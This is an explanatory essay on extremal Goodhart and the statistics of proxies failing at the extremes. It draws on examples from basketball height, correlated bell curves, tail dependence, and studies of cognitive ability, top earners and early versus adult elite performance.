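# Extremal Goodhart: how proxies fail outside the range in which they were observed

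## Proxies, goals and the range in which they agree

Extremal Goodhart is one way a measurement stops being a good guide to what it stands for. People often cannot measure what they want, so they measure a proxy, something that goes along with it. They use exam marks as a proxy for learning, blood pressure for the risk of a stroke, and a predicted score for the quality of a design that nobody has built. They trust the proxy because it agreed with the goal in the cases they looked at. When someone then uses it to search for the best case, the search turns up cases unlike any in the original data, where the agreement may weaken, vanish or reverse. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which is based on an idea the British economist Charles Goodhart put forward in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Doctors have met the problem in drug trials, engineers in computational design, and AI developers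 in training language models.

The goal is what the person doing the optimizing wants, and the proxy is a measurable stand-in for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the goal as G and the proxy as M, and treat each as a function that gives every possible case s a number, G(s) or M(s).

Suppose a basketball scout has to choose among thousands of young men and has no time to watch them play. Ability is the goal, and height can serve as the proxy because it takes seconds to measure. The two correlate, so knowing one helps to predict the other. The correlation coefficient measures this on a scale from −1, where one quantity falls in perfect step as the other rises, through 0 to 1, where they rise in perfect step. The average player in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the top American league, was 6 ft 6.3 in (199 cm) tall in 2024, according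 to Sports Illustrated. The average man is about 20 cm shorter, at 178.4 cm, according to Our World in Data's *Human Height*, based on men born between 1980 and 1994 in Europe, North America, Australia and East Asia.

A distribution describes how often each value occurs, which an average does not show. Adult height within a population roughly follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, with most men near the average and fewer at heights further from it. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve. For these men it is 7.59 cm, and about 95% of them are within two standard deviations of the average. The rare heights at either end are called the tails.

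### Selecting by a threshold

Optimizing means pushing toward high values of something, and the simplest way to do this is to select. The scout sets a threshold c and keeps only the people for whom M(s) ≥ c. Optimizing harder means raising c. Manheim and Garrabrant use this as their basic model. It also covers a search that tries a million candidates and keeps the top scorer, which in effect sets c so high that only one candidate passes.

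Raising c leaves fewer cases, and the numbers fall faster than most people would guess. If the bell curve holds all the way out, the figures from Our World in Data imply the following:

| Threshold c | Men at or above it |
| --- | --- |
| 190 cm | 1 in 16 |
| 200 cm | 1 in 450 |
| 210 cm | 1 in 64,000 |
| 220 cm | 1 in 47 million |

Going from 190 to 200 cm shrinks the group by a factor of almost 30, while going from 210 to 220 cm shrinks it by a factor of more than 700.

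Raising a height threshold also changes the mix of reasons why the people above it are tall. *The aetiology of extreme tall stature in a screened Finnish paediatric population* (Kärkinen, Sorakunnas and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the records of 424 children who stood at least three standard deviations above the average for their age and sex, and divided them into four groups by height. In the least tall group, one child (under 1%) had a primary growth disorder, an inborn condition such as Marfan syndrome, which affects connective tissue and can damage the aorta. In the tallest group, 11 children (10%) did. Some of that difference may come from more testing, since 49 children in the tallest group had genetic tests, compared with 22 in the least tall. Hormonal disorders, mostly ones that cause early signs of puberty, were more common in the shorter half.

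At much greater heights, the main cause is a rare condition called pituitary gigantism, in which a gland at the base of the brain produces too much growth hormone. Harju, Saari and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of disorders associated with tall stature in childhood*, found four cases among 1,144,503 Finnish children. Yet most of the tallest people on record have had the condition, according to Guinness World Records' *Robert Wadlow*. A scout can ignore gigantism if the minimum height is 190 cm, but not if it is 250 cm, because most of the candidates would then have the condition.

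The scout's trust in height rests on a particular set of people, such as the players on NBA rosters in the 2025–26 season. The shortest was Yuki Kawamura, whom the league lists at 5 ft 7 in (170 cm), according to Sports Illustrated's *Shortest NBA Players in 2025–26 (and All Time)*. Sports Illustrated's *Tallest NBA Players of 2025–26 (and All Time)* lists 42 players of seven feet or more, the tallest being Victor Wembanyama at 7 ft 4 in (224 cm). In this example, the players form the observed range, which is the set of cases in which someone measured the relation between proxy and goal.

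The observed range depends on more than height. Everyone in the set is also an adult fit enough to play professional sport, so a man of 200 cm with a serious heart condition lies outside the range, even though his height is ordinary for the league.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Stated in a sentence, Goodhart's law holds that the relation between a proxy and a goal tends to break down once people use the proxy to steer. Goodhart originally wrote, in a line that Manheim and Garrabrant quote, that any pattern found in statistics tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that the law lumps together at least four mechanisms:

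- Regressional Goodhart: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise, and the goal turns out lower than the proxy suggested.
- Extremal Goodhart: extreme values of the proxy occur in circumstances unlike those in which people observed the correlation.
- Causal Goodhart: proxy and goal go together although the proxy does not produce the goal, so forcing the proxy up leaves the goal where it was.
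- Adversarial Goodhart: other agents, with goals of their own, learn which proxy is in use and arrange to score well on it.

Basketball can illustrate the regressional, causal and adversarial effects. If height is the proxy and skill is the goal, the regressional effect means that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player in the world, whose height Garrabrant gave in 2017 as 6 ft 3 in. Someone who notices that players are tall and takes up the game in order to grow makes the causal mistake, with skill as the proxy and height as the goal. Aspiring players who lie about their height are an example of the adversarial effect. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that selection by a threshold is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects. The causal effect requires someone to intervene in the system, and the adversarial effect requires a second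 party.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant, objects to including the regressional effect on the list because it amounts to saying that an imperfect measure gives imperfect results. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height is as good a guide among seven-footers as among shorter players, and the proxy has not broken down. Garrabrant partly concedes the point by calling this effect by far the most benign of the four. It is also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not identical. The objection is right that a steady shortfall is different from a breakdown and calls for a different response.

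### The tallest man on record

In Garrabrant's definition of extremal Goodhart, "worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value" may differ greatly from the everyday ones where people saw proxy and goal go together. A "world" here is a possible case, such as one candidate on the scout's list. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person whose height is well documented.

Wadlow measured 2.72 m (8 ft 11.1 in) on 27 June 1940, according to Guinness World Records' *Tallest man ever*. A scout using only a list of heights would have ranked him first. But gigantism had caused his height, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. He died less than three weeks after that measurement, at 22, from an infected blister caused by a badly fitted brace. John Rogan, the second tallest person on record at 2.67 m, could not stand or walk at all.

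Wadlow's height was measured accurately, so the error lay entirely in what it was taken to imply about his ability. On the bell curve above, he would be more than 12 standard deviations taller than average, and we would not expect even one such man among all the people who have ever lived. His height came from a different process than the one that produces ordinary tall men, and the correlation between height and ability among healthy players gave no information about that process.

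Checking the correlation in a bigger sample would not have helped the scout. If height and ability correlate at 0.5 in an invented population of a million men, we can add four men who are nine standard deviations above average in height and three below in ability. That makes them roughly as common as gigantism was among the Finnish children. The correlation falls only to 0.4998, a change too small to detect in any study. Yet a scout who sets the threshold at six standard deviations will get those four men and almost certainly nobody else. Garrabrant argues more generally that so few natural cases have a very high proxy value that all of them could have a low goal value without noticeably changing the correlation.

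A proxy can also fail at the extremes without disease being the cause. In another of Garrabrant's examples, humans evolved a liking for sugar when it was scarce and sweetness correlated with nutrition and survival. People who can now have as much sugar as they like eat far too much and become less healthy. In other cases, the proxy fails because a formula is too simple to hold at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as a separate subtype from cases where the way things work really changes there.

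### Three questions about a proxy

Complaints about proxies often run together three things that can come apart.

The case that scores highest on the proxy usually isn't the best by the goal, and often this does no harm. Height, for example, is a proxy for basketball ability. In May 2026 Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, a guard, won the NBA's most valuable player award for the second year running (Sam, 2026, *Shai Gilgeous-Alexander Wins 2025-26 NBA MVP Award*). Wembanyama, the tallest player in the league, was a finalist. Height is only one ingredient of ability, and the tallest candidate is unlikely to have the most of every other ingredient.

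More of the proxy can still mean more of the goal even when the option with the highest proxy score is not the best one. A scout who knows only players' heights does better, on average, to choose a 7 ft player than a 6 ft one. When regressional error is the only problem, Garrabrant therefore recommends choosing the option with the highest proxy value. It will be worse than its score suggests, but it is still the best bet. This holds for noise that follows a bell curve, but noise with a heavier tail can behave worse. Somewhere between Wembanyama's height and Wadlow's, being taller stops meaning being better at basketball, and data on ordinary players cannot show where.

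Unlike the other two questions, whether the optimizer has gone outside the range of the data depends only on the cases and not on the goal. The scout can answer it by comparing the new candidates with the old ones, before anyone sees them play. If the new candidates are outside that range, this is only a reason for caution. Shawn Bradley, who played in the NBA from 1993 to 2005, is 2.29 m tall. That is taller than anyone in the league today, so a scout working from the 2025–26 rosters would have no data on a man of his height. *Common DNA Variants Accurately Rank an Individual of Extreme Height* (Sexton, Ebbert and colleagues, 2018) reports that Bradley has no known medical condition, and that he ranked first among 1,021 people on a score computed from common gene variants linked to height. The score accounted for only about one centimetre of his extra height, but it suggests that he has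 unusually many of the causes that make other people tall, whereas Wadlow's height had a cause that most tall people lack.

For extremal Goodhart to occur, the optimizer must move outside the range of the data, and the proxy must relate to the goal differently there. Wadlow's case meets both conditions, but Bradley's meets only the first.

### Two meanings of "surrogate"

The term "surrogate" refers to different kinds of proxy in medicine and engineering. In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that doctors use in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as cholesterol level in place of heart attacks or survival. In engineering, a surrogate model is a function learned from the results of past experiments. Engineers use it to predict the quality of new designs, and they optimize the prediction because experiments are slow and expensive. A cholesterol reading is measured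 in an actual patient, but its link to heart attacks can fail. A surrogate model's score for an untested design is itself a guess, with less evidence to support it the further the design lies from the past experiments.

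## Why the top scorer on one measure is rarely the top scorer on another

The tallest player in the NBA is not the best one, and for most pairs of correlated measures, the top scorer on one is likewise not the top scorer on the other. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives more examples. A fast serve helps in tennis, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. The baseball pitches that leave the hand fastest are not the ones that cross the plate fastest, although the two speeds correlate closely.

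Trade-offs may explain some of these mismatches. Great height might make a player less agile, and a tennis player who works only on the serve might neglect the rest of the game. Lewis guesses that such trade-offs are common, but finds it hard to believe that every pair of measures has one. The mismatch also appears where more of the proxy is always better.

### The ellipse and the toy model

Lewis plots each case as a point, with its proxy value M on the horizontal axis and its goal value G on the vertical axis. If the two correlate, the points form a cloud shaped roughly like a tilted ellipse, which gets narrower as the correlation gets stronger. Because the ellipse is rounded at the top right, its rightmost point and its highest point are in different places. At a correlation of 0.8, an ellipse that extends three standard deviations from the mean on each axis has its rightmost point at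 a proxy value of 3 and a goal value of 2.4. Its highest point is at a proxy value of 2.4 and a goal value of 3. The top scorer on the proxy tends to be near the rightmost point, and the top scorer on the goal near the highest.

The ellipse marks where the points thin out and is not a hard boundary. In a small sample, one case may well lead on both measures. Lewis notes that the sample must be large enough to fill in the bulges of the ellipse, and that a tighter correlation requires a larger sample.

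We can explain the picture with a toy model. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two traits are independent and each follow a bell curve. We can then score wealth as the sum of the two traits, each measured in standard deviations from its average. This model has no trade-offs, and more intelligence always means more wealth on average.

In a population where 10 people are at least four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 430 are at least three above (Lewis says around 500). The traits are independent, so both groups are average in conscientiousness, but the most conscientious of 430 people will usually be further above average than the most conscientious of 10. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact values and approximations for the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve, which is 1.54 standard deviations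 for 10 draws and about 2.99 for 430. The richest of the 10 therefore has a total of about 4 + 1.54 = 5.54, and the richest of the 430 about 3 + 2.99 = 5.99.

The same calculation for lower thresholds gives a peak in the middle:

| Intelligence | People at or above it | Highest conscientiousness expected among them | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 50,000 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| +2 | 7,200 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
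| +3 | 430 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| +4 | 10 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

These totals are slightly low because they treat everyone in a group as being exactly at its threshold. Such a population has about 316,000 people, and its richest person has an expected total of about 6.5, with an average of 3.3 from each trait. The most intelligent person has about 4.6 in intelligence and, on average, no extra conscientiousness.

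Intelligence is still a useful guide to wealth. The average person at +4 is richer than the average person at +3 by a full unit. The richest individual comes from the +3 group only because that group is so much larger, and nobody can identify that person from the intelligence scores. Lewis therefore advises betting on the highest score, as Garrabrant does, and applies this advice to choosing charities.

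Lewis also gives a geometric version of the argument, which contains a mistake. We can write each measure as a list of numbers, one per case, subtract the average, and treat the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per case. The cosine of the angle between the two arrows is the correlation r. Moving some distance along the proxy's arrow covers only r times that distance in the direction of the goal's arrow, so the expected goal is less extreme than the proxy.

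The cosine is r, but Lewis's post equates it with R-squared, the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which here is r². From an R-squared of 0.5 the post derives an angle of 60 degrees, and concludes that a case at +4 on the proxy should be at +2 on the goal. The correct values are an r of 0.71 and an angle of 45 degrees, so the expected goal is +2.83. The toy model, where intelligence accounts for half of the variation in wealth, gives the same result. A person at +4 in intelligence has an average total of 4, which is 2.83 standard deviations because the standard deviation of the total is √2. The error exaggerates the shortfall, but the argument holds for any cosine below 1.

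### What to expect from the top scorer

Suppose that M and G both follow a bell curve, measured so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that together they form the elliptical cloud described above. Statisticians call these standard normal variables. If their correlation is r, we can write the goal in the form that *Large Deviations of Bivariate Gaussian Extrema* (2019) uses in its proofs:

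G = rM + √(1 − r²) Z

Z is another standard normal variable, independent of M, and stands for everything else that affects the goal. The square root keeps the standard deviation of G at 1. For a case with a proxy value of x, the expected goal is rx, and the actual goal scatters around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), which is the same at every x.

With r = 0.8 the scatter is 0.6, and the top scorer on the proxy does as follows:

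| Candidates | Expected proxy | Expected goal | Gap | Candidates with a higher goal than that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 | 5 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 3.89 | 0.97 | 50 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 5.16 | 1.29 | 1,300 |

The gap between the top scorer's expected proxy score and expected goal score is (1 − r) times the expected proxy score, so it grows as the search gets larger. It is also how much the searcher loses by selecting on the proxy instead of the goal. Among 1,000 candidates, the expected goal score is 3.24 for the candidate who is best by the goal and 2.59 for the one with the highest proxy score.

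By this measure the proxy gets worse as the search grows, yet the expected goal keeps rising, from 1.23 to 5.16. When the search grows from a thousand candidates to a million, about 50 others would beat the person chosen, instead of 5, but that person is better than 99.995% of the field instead of 99.5%. The expected goal keeps rising because the model assumes that the relation is the same everywhere and that the noise also follows a bell curve. If the noise has a heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal can level off or fall. People disagree about whether a growing gap counts as extremal Goodhart while the expected goal is still rising.

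### How often one case leads on both

The chance that the same candidate scores highest on both the proxy and the goal falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. With two candidates and a correlation of 0.5 between proxy and goal, the chance is two in three. In Gwern's simulations, an even chance required a correlation of about 0.78 with 10 candidates and 0.91 with 100.

Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, studied questions such as whether the wettest day on record at one weather station was also the wettest at another. In a larger group of n cases, the chance that the same case leads on both measures is exactly n times the average of F(M, G)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(M, G) is the probability that a random case scores lower on both measures than a case with scores M and G. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance is about 20% for 1,000 cases and 8% for a million.

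If two measures have any positive correlation, the chance that the same candidate scores highest on both does not approach 1/n, as it would if the measures were unrelated. Gwern claims that it eventually does, and *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* (2026), an essay about people who reach the top of several fields, repeats the claim. For normal variables, the highest proxy value and the highest goal value do become independent as the sample grows, but this does not determine how fast the chance of a shared winner falls.

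The correct rate follows from a result by Gnedin, which *Multivariate records based on dominance* (Hwang and Tsai, 2010) reports, for the chance that the latest case in a sequence beats all earlier ones on every measure. Each of the n cases is equally likely to be the overall winner, so multiplying that chance by n gives the chance that some case tops every measure. For two measures with correlation r, this chance shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power −(1 − r)/(1 + r), ignoring a factor logarithmic in n.

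With no correlation, the power is −1, so the chance of a shared winner is 1/n. At a correlation of 0.8, the power is only −1/9. Among a million candidates, a shared winner is therefore about 80,000 times as likely as it would be if the measures were unrelated. The chance still falls toward zero as the list grows, so we should expect a mismatch at the top of a long enough list even with an excellent proxy. Gwern rightly warns against arguing that A must be irrelevant to B because the leader on A does not lead on B.

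### Correlation within a slice of the data

People who look only at the top of a list often find that the correlation there is weak, and conclude that the proxy has stopped working. But correlation falls in any narrow slice of the data. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, give a formula for normal variables:

r(slice) = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/V)

V is the variance of the proxy inside the slice (the square of its standard deviation), as a share of its variance in the whole population. For an overall correlation of 0.8, the formula gives these values:

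| Cases kept, by proxy value | Correlation among them |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.80 |
| Top half | 0.63 |
| Top tenth | 0.48 |
| Top hundredth | 0.38 |
| Middle tenth | 0.10 |

The correlation is lowest in the middle of the distribution. The middle tenth of a bell curve covers a narrower range of values than the top tenth, so differences in the proxy are tiny compared with the scatter in the goal. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. It doesn't change the relation between proxy and goal, because in every slice one more unit of proxy still adds 0.8 units of goal on average, and the scatter around that line is still 0.6. To find out whether a proxy has weakened at the top, we should therefore look at the slope of the line, not the correlation.

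Selecting on a mixture of two traits weakens the correlation between them more than selecting on one trait does, and can make it negative. Suppose a college admits the 10% of applicants with the highest total of mathematics and verbal scores, and the two scores are independent among applicants. An admitted student with a modest mathematics score must have an excellent verbal score, or the total would have been too low. Among admitted students, the correlation between the scores is −0.71. Even if the scores correlate at 0.5 among applicants, the correlation among admitted students is −0.33. This is called Berkson's paradox, after the American statistician Joseph Berkson.

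Selecting people on a combination of two traits can make a proxy seem to reverse at the extremes. NBA teams choose players for both height and skill, so a short player has to be unusually skilled to get into the league. A scout who studied only NBA players could find that the taller ones are less skilled, even if height and skill were unrelated or positively correlated among young men in general. The slope of skill on height would be misleading too, because the teams selected partly on skill. The scout would need data on the people the teams turned down.

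### When extremes arrive together

So far the leading cases on two normal measures have drifted apart as the sample grew. Other kinds of data behave differently, and tail dependence measures the difference. It is the chance that one variable is extreme given that another is equally extreme, in the limit of ever greater extremes:

λ = limit, as q approaches 1, of P(G > G_q | M > M_q)

M_q is the proxy value that a fraction q of all cases fall below, and G_q is the same for the goal. With q = 0.99, for example, the formula gives the share of the top 1% by proxy who are also in the top 1% by goal. If λ is zero, that share approaches zero as q approaches 1. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives λ for several kinds of joint distribution, and for normal variables it is zero.

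This follows from the formula for G. A case with a proxy of x has an expected goal of rx, so it needs (1 − r)x of luck to reach a goal of x. Dividing by the scatter, √(1 − r²), gives the luck required in standard deviations, x√((1 − r)/(1 + r)). At a correlation of 0.8, this is x/3. A case at +3 on the proxy then needs at least one standard deviation of luck, which happens 16% of the time. At +6 it needs two (2.3%), and at +9 it needs three (0.13%). For any correlation below 1, the luck required grows in proportion to x, so the chance goes to zero as x increases. Most cases above a high threshold are only just above it, so the same result holds for the group above the threshold as a whole.

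The overlap shrinks so slowly that its limit can be misleading. At a correlation of 0.8, 56% of the top tenth by proxy are also in the top tenth by goal. The share is 37% for the top hundredth, 26% for the top thousandth and about 10% for the top millionth. If the measures were unrelated, the last figure would be one in a million.

The Student t distribution resembles the normal bell curve but has heavier tails. The lower its "degrees of freedom", written ν, the heavier the tails. To make a pair of Student t variables, we can take two correlated normal variables and multiply both by the same random factor. A large factor moves both values further from zero, so their extremes tend to occur together.

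The part of a joint distribution that describes how the ranks of two variables go together, whatever the shape of each variable separately, is called a copula. Tail dependence is a property of the copula alone. For the Student t copula the formula is:

λ = 2 T( −√((ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r)) )

T(y) is the probability that a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom is below y. With ν = 4 and r = 0.8, the number under the root is 5 × 0.2/1.8 = 0.556, its root is 0.745, and T(−0.745) is 0.245, so λ is 0.49. About half of the cases that are extreme on one measure are equally extreme on the other, however far out we go. Even at a correlation of zero, λ is 0.08 because the shared factor remains.

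This also changes the chance that one case leads on both measures. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev prove that this chance approaches a fixed value as the number of cases grows, and that the value is zero only if the extremes become independent. They also show that the value lies between λ/2 and λ. In the Student t example, it is therefore between 24% and 49%.

The 2026 essay looks for something similar in human careers. Its main example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who succeeded as a bodybuilder, an actor, a politician and a property investor. By its calculation, if success in each field were independent, the expected number of people at the top of four fields would be about one in a hundred billion. Its explanation is that each success made the next easier, as when bodybuilding fame led to film roles. Such a chain, or a shared cause, can make extremes coincide.

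But the Schwarzenegger calculation assumes that success in one field is independent of success in another, which is much less realistic than assuming correlated bell curves. Suppose two fields each have 100,000 leading figures among 8 billion people. We would expect about one person to belong to both groups if success in the two fields were independent, but about 1,000 if it followed normal distributions with a correlation of 0.5, even though these have zero tail dependence. Finding many people who excel at two things is therefore not evidence that the tails are linked in the limit.

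Extremes can coincide even when neither variable has a heavy tail, so the essay is also mistaken that both need one. Suppose we transformed each variable in the Student t pair above to follow an exact normal distribution, while preserving its ranks. λ would still be 0.49, because it depends only on the ranks.

Financial markets are the standard example of extremes that occur together. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 22.6%, and Malevergne and Sornette note that every company in the index lost value. A bank that models share prices as correlated normal variables assumes that, as losses get larger, joint losses become ever rarer relative to single ones. *Maxima of a triangular array of multivariate Gaussian sequence* (2014) warns that this may seriously underestimate the probability of extremes.

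Analysts often report that correlations between shares rise in turbulent times, but Malevergne and Sornette show that part of the rise can come from how the analysts select the days. If two shares have normally distributed returns with a fixed correlation of 0.5, and an analyst keeps only the days when one of them moved by more than two standard deviations in either direction, the correlation on those days is 0.81. The selected days include both large gains and large losses, so their returns are more spread out than in the full data, which raises the correlation, just as restricting the range lowers it.

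Weak tail dependence is hard to detect. As ν rises, the Student t copula approaches the normal copula, and at a correlation of 0.8, λ falls from 0.49 at ν = 4 to 0.29 at ν = 10 and 0.07 at ν = 30. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* finds that a λ of 0.05 or less cannot be distinguished from zero at the usual 95% confidence level. Two models can therefore fit the same observations equally well but give different estimates of how often the most extreme cases coincide.

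## What data on income, ability and achievement show at the top

There are two possible explanations for why the cleverest people are not the richest. In the statistical explanation, which the toy model of wealth illustrates, ability always helps, but some of the many slightly less clever people end up richer. In the other, "too much of a good thing", more of the proxy makes the goal worse beyond some level, as would happen if extreme intelligence made people harder to work with. The average value of the goal keeps rising with the proxy under the statistical explanation, but eventually falls under the other.

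A popular, weaker version of the second idea is that the benefit stops but does not reverse. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, quote the writer Malcolm Gladwell, who claimed that extra intelligence brings no measurable advantage above an IQ of around 120. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 9% of people score 120 or more.

### Whether very high ability hurts

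In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested whether greater ability stops helping or becomes harmful beyond some level. They compared ability in youth with later outcomes in work, education, health and social life, using data on 48,558 people from four representative cohort studies in the United States and Britain, which began as early as 1957. Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or hardly depended on it. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only 0.1% more of the variation on average, and most of the larger departures from a straight line did not recur in other cohorts or survey waves. They found no level at which higher scores stopped helping, and no harm from high ability.

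The 0.1% figure is good evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 120, but weaker evidence about higher levels, because a representative sample has few people there. Suppose an outcome improves by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of ability, and the improvement stops at an IQ of 120. The best curve would then explain about 0.6% more of the variation than a straight line. If the improvement stopped at 130, the gain would be 0.13%, which is close to the average Brown and colleagues found. A plateau among the top 2% could therefore be hard to detect with this statistic.

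Some outcomes do have a curved relationship with ability. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* and adult finances reports that people of average ability had more debt than those at either end. The trend reverses, but lower debt among the most able is hardly a disadvantage. For financial stress, a straight line fitted best.

### Comparing people within the top 1%

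To see what happens at higher levels, researchers need many people with very high scores. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in 1971, found them by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college admission test. Most of these high scorers would have been near full marks on a test designed for their age, but the SAT spread their scores out. Children qualified for the top 1% with a mathematics score of at least 390 and for the top 0.01% with at least 700, and they could also qualify on the verbal section.

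Kell and Wai compare three groups from the project by what share of each had reached various milestones as adults:

| Ability at 12 or 13 | Doctorate | Peer-reviewed publication | National Science Foundation grant | National Institutes of Health grant | Patent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 24% | 21% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Top 0.5% | 31% | 32% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Top 0.01% | 44% | 24% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |

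In the general population, about 2% of people have a doctorate and 1% have a patent. Even the least selective group here is far above those rates, and the top 0.01% has even higher rates of doctorates, patents and National Science Foundation grants. The rate for National Institutes of Health grants stays level, however, and the rate for publications drops from 32% to 24%.

That drop could be a real reversal, but age may also explain it. The top 0.01% took the test about eight years after the top 1%, so they had had less time to publish when researchers counted their publications. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) followed a second group of the same ability, 259 people whom Duke University's talent programme had identified as children. By the age of 40, 37% had doctorates, a higher share than in the top 0.5% above, but only 9% had patents, a lower share. The evidence that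 achievement keeps rising with ability is therefore good between the top 1% and the top 0.5%, and patchier beyond that.

The project chose people by the proxy, their test scores, and then waited to see how they did. Choosing people by score does not distort the average outcome at each score, as choosing them by success would. Ambitious families may have been more likely to enter their children for the test, which could have raised the rates in all three groups.

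### Top earners in Sweden and Finland

The best-known example of a plateau comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men once took a cognitive test for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched men's scores with their later wages. The sample included 59,387 men who took the test at 18 or 19, and the wages covered 11 years centred on age 40, according to details quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023). Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men who earned just less than them.

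A test ceiling probably did not cause this plateau. The Swedish scale runs from 1 to 9, so it cannot separate a very able man from an extraordinary one, but the plateau is at roughly 7.4, well below the maximum. A ceiling also would not make the top 1% score lower than the group just below them. The income measure is a more serious concern because it counts wages but leaves out profits and investment gains, which matter most to the rich.

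Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis on similar data from Finland and found no plateau. The main sample covers men born between 1962 and 1974, with earnings measured at ages 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves look almost the same up to the top tenth of earners, but above that, average ability rises faster in Finland. Among the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had the highest possible test score. Replacing the nine-point scale with a much finer one made little difference.

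Terviö could not explain why the countries differ. The Finnish records blur the highest wages, but that should flatten the curve at the top rather than steepen it. Other possible explanations are differences in how each country separates earnings from capital income and in how hard future top earners tried on the test. Until someone explains the difference, the Swedish plateau should not count as a general fact about top earners.

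Even if the plateau in ability among top earners is general, it does not show that higher ability stops raising income. Keuschnigg and colleagues grouped men by income and averaged the ability in each group. To learn whether higher ability still raises income, we would have to group men by ability and average their income, and that curve can have a different shape.

Suppose income is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person in a hundred, regardless of ability, also gets a break worth five units of income. The averages are then as follows:

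| Level | Average ability of people at that income | Average income of people at that ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| +2 | 0.99 | 2.05 |
| +3 | 1.41 | 3.05 |
| +4 | 1.25 | 4.05 |
| +5 | 0.40 | 5.05 |

The middle column rises, levels off and then falls, because most people with extreme incomes got there through the lucky break. The right-hand column rises at a constant rate, so a given increase in ability is worth exactly as much at the top as anywhere else.

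Keuschnigg and colleagues point to luck and family background. They build on models by Denrell and Liu, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. In one model, each success makes the next more likely. Moderately skilled people are far more common than brilliant ones, so those who get lucky early outnumber the brilliant at the highest levels of success.

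The Swedish result is relevant to a different proxy, salary as a measure of intelligence. An employer who judged applicants' intelligence by their previous salaries would do well up to €60,000 but would learn almost nothing from differences in salary above that.

### Early stars and adult champions

Coaches and schools often use early performance as a proxy for adult performance. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers in sport, science, music, chess and other fields. It found that early and adult stars are nearly 90% different people. In sport, 82% of junior internationals never competed internationally as seniors, and 72% of senior internationals had not done so as juniors.

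The 90% figure makes the overlap look smaller than most readers would expect, because Güllich and colleagues divide the number of people who were stars at both ages by the number who were stars at either. By that measure, two equally long lists that share half their names are 67% different. They also report that the odds of becoming a senior international were 49 times as high for junior internationals as for everyone else in their sport. Most champions still come from the "everyone else" group, because it includes more than 99% of young athletes.

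This finding fits the statistical explanation. If early and adult performance followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.7, and the elite were the top 1% at each age, then 27% of the adult elite would have been in the early elite, and the odds ratio would be about 49. The match is rough because the real elites were rarer than 1%, but a small overlap is compatible with a strong proxy.

Güllich and colleagues also report that the very best adults had performed worse when young than adults just below them. They found this pattern when comparing 508 world-class athletes with 420 national-class ones, and 330 Nobel laureates with 1,595 nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those who reached only fourth to tenth, but their ratings at age 14 had been 62 points lower. The chess comparison includes only 24 players. If ratings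 at 14 vary among such players with a standard deviation of 100 points, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes had, and other sports more. One proposed explanation is that early specialization may lead to burnout and overuse injuries, in which case too much early practice in one sport would itself harm performance.

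Critics say the negative relation comes from studying only people who succeeded. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard, who calls it "the mechanical consequence of selection". Güllich and colleagues reply that a restricted range could not turn a positive relation negative. They are right in the simplest case, where both measures follow bell curves and studying only a slice of the range shrinks the correlation but leaves it positive.

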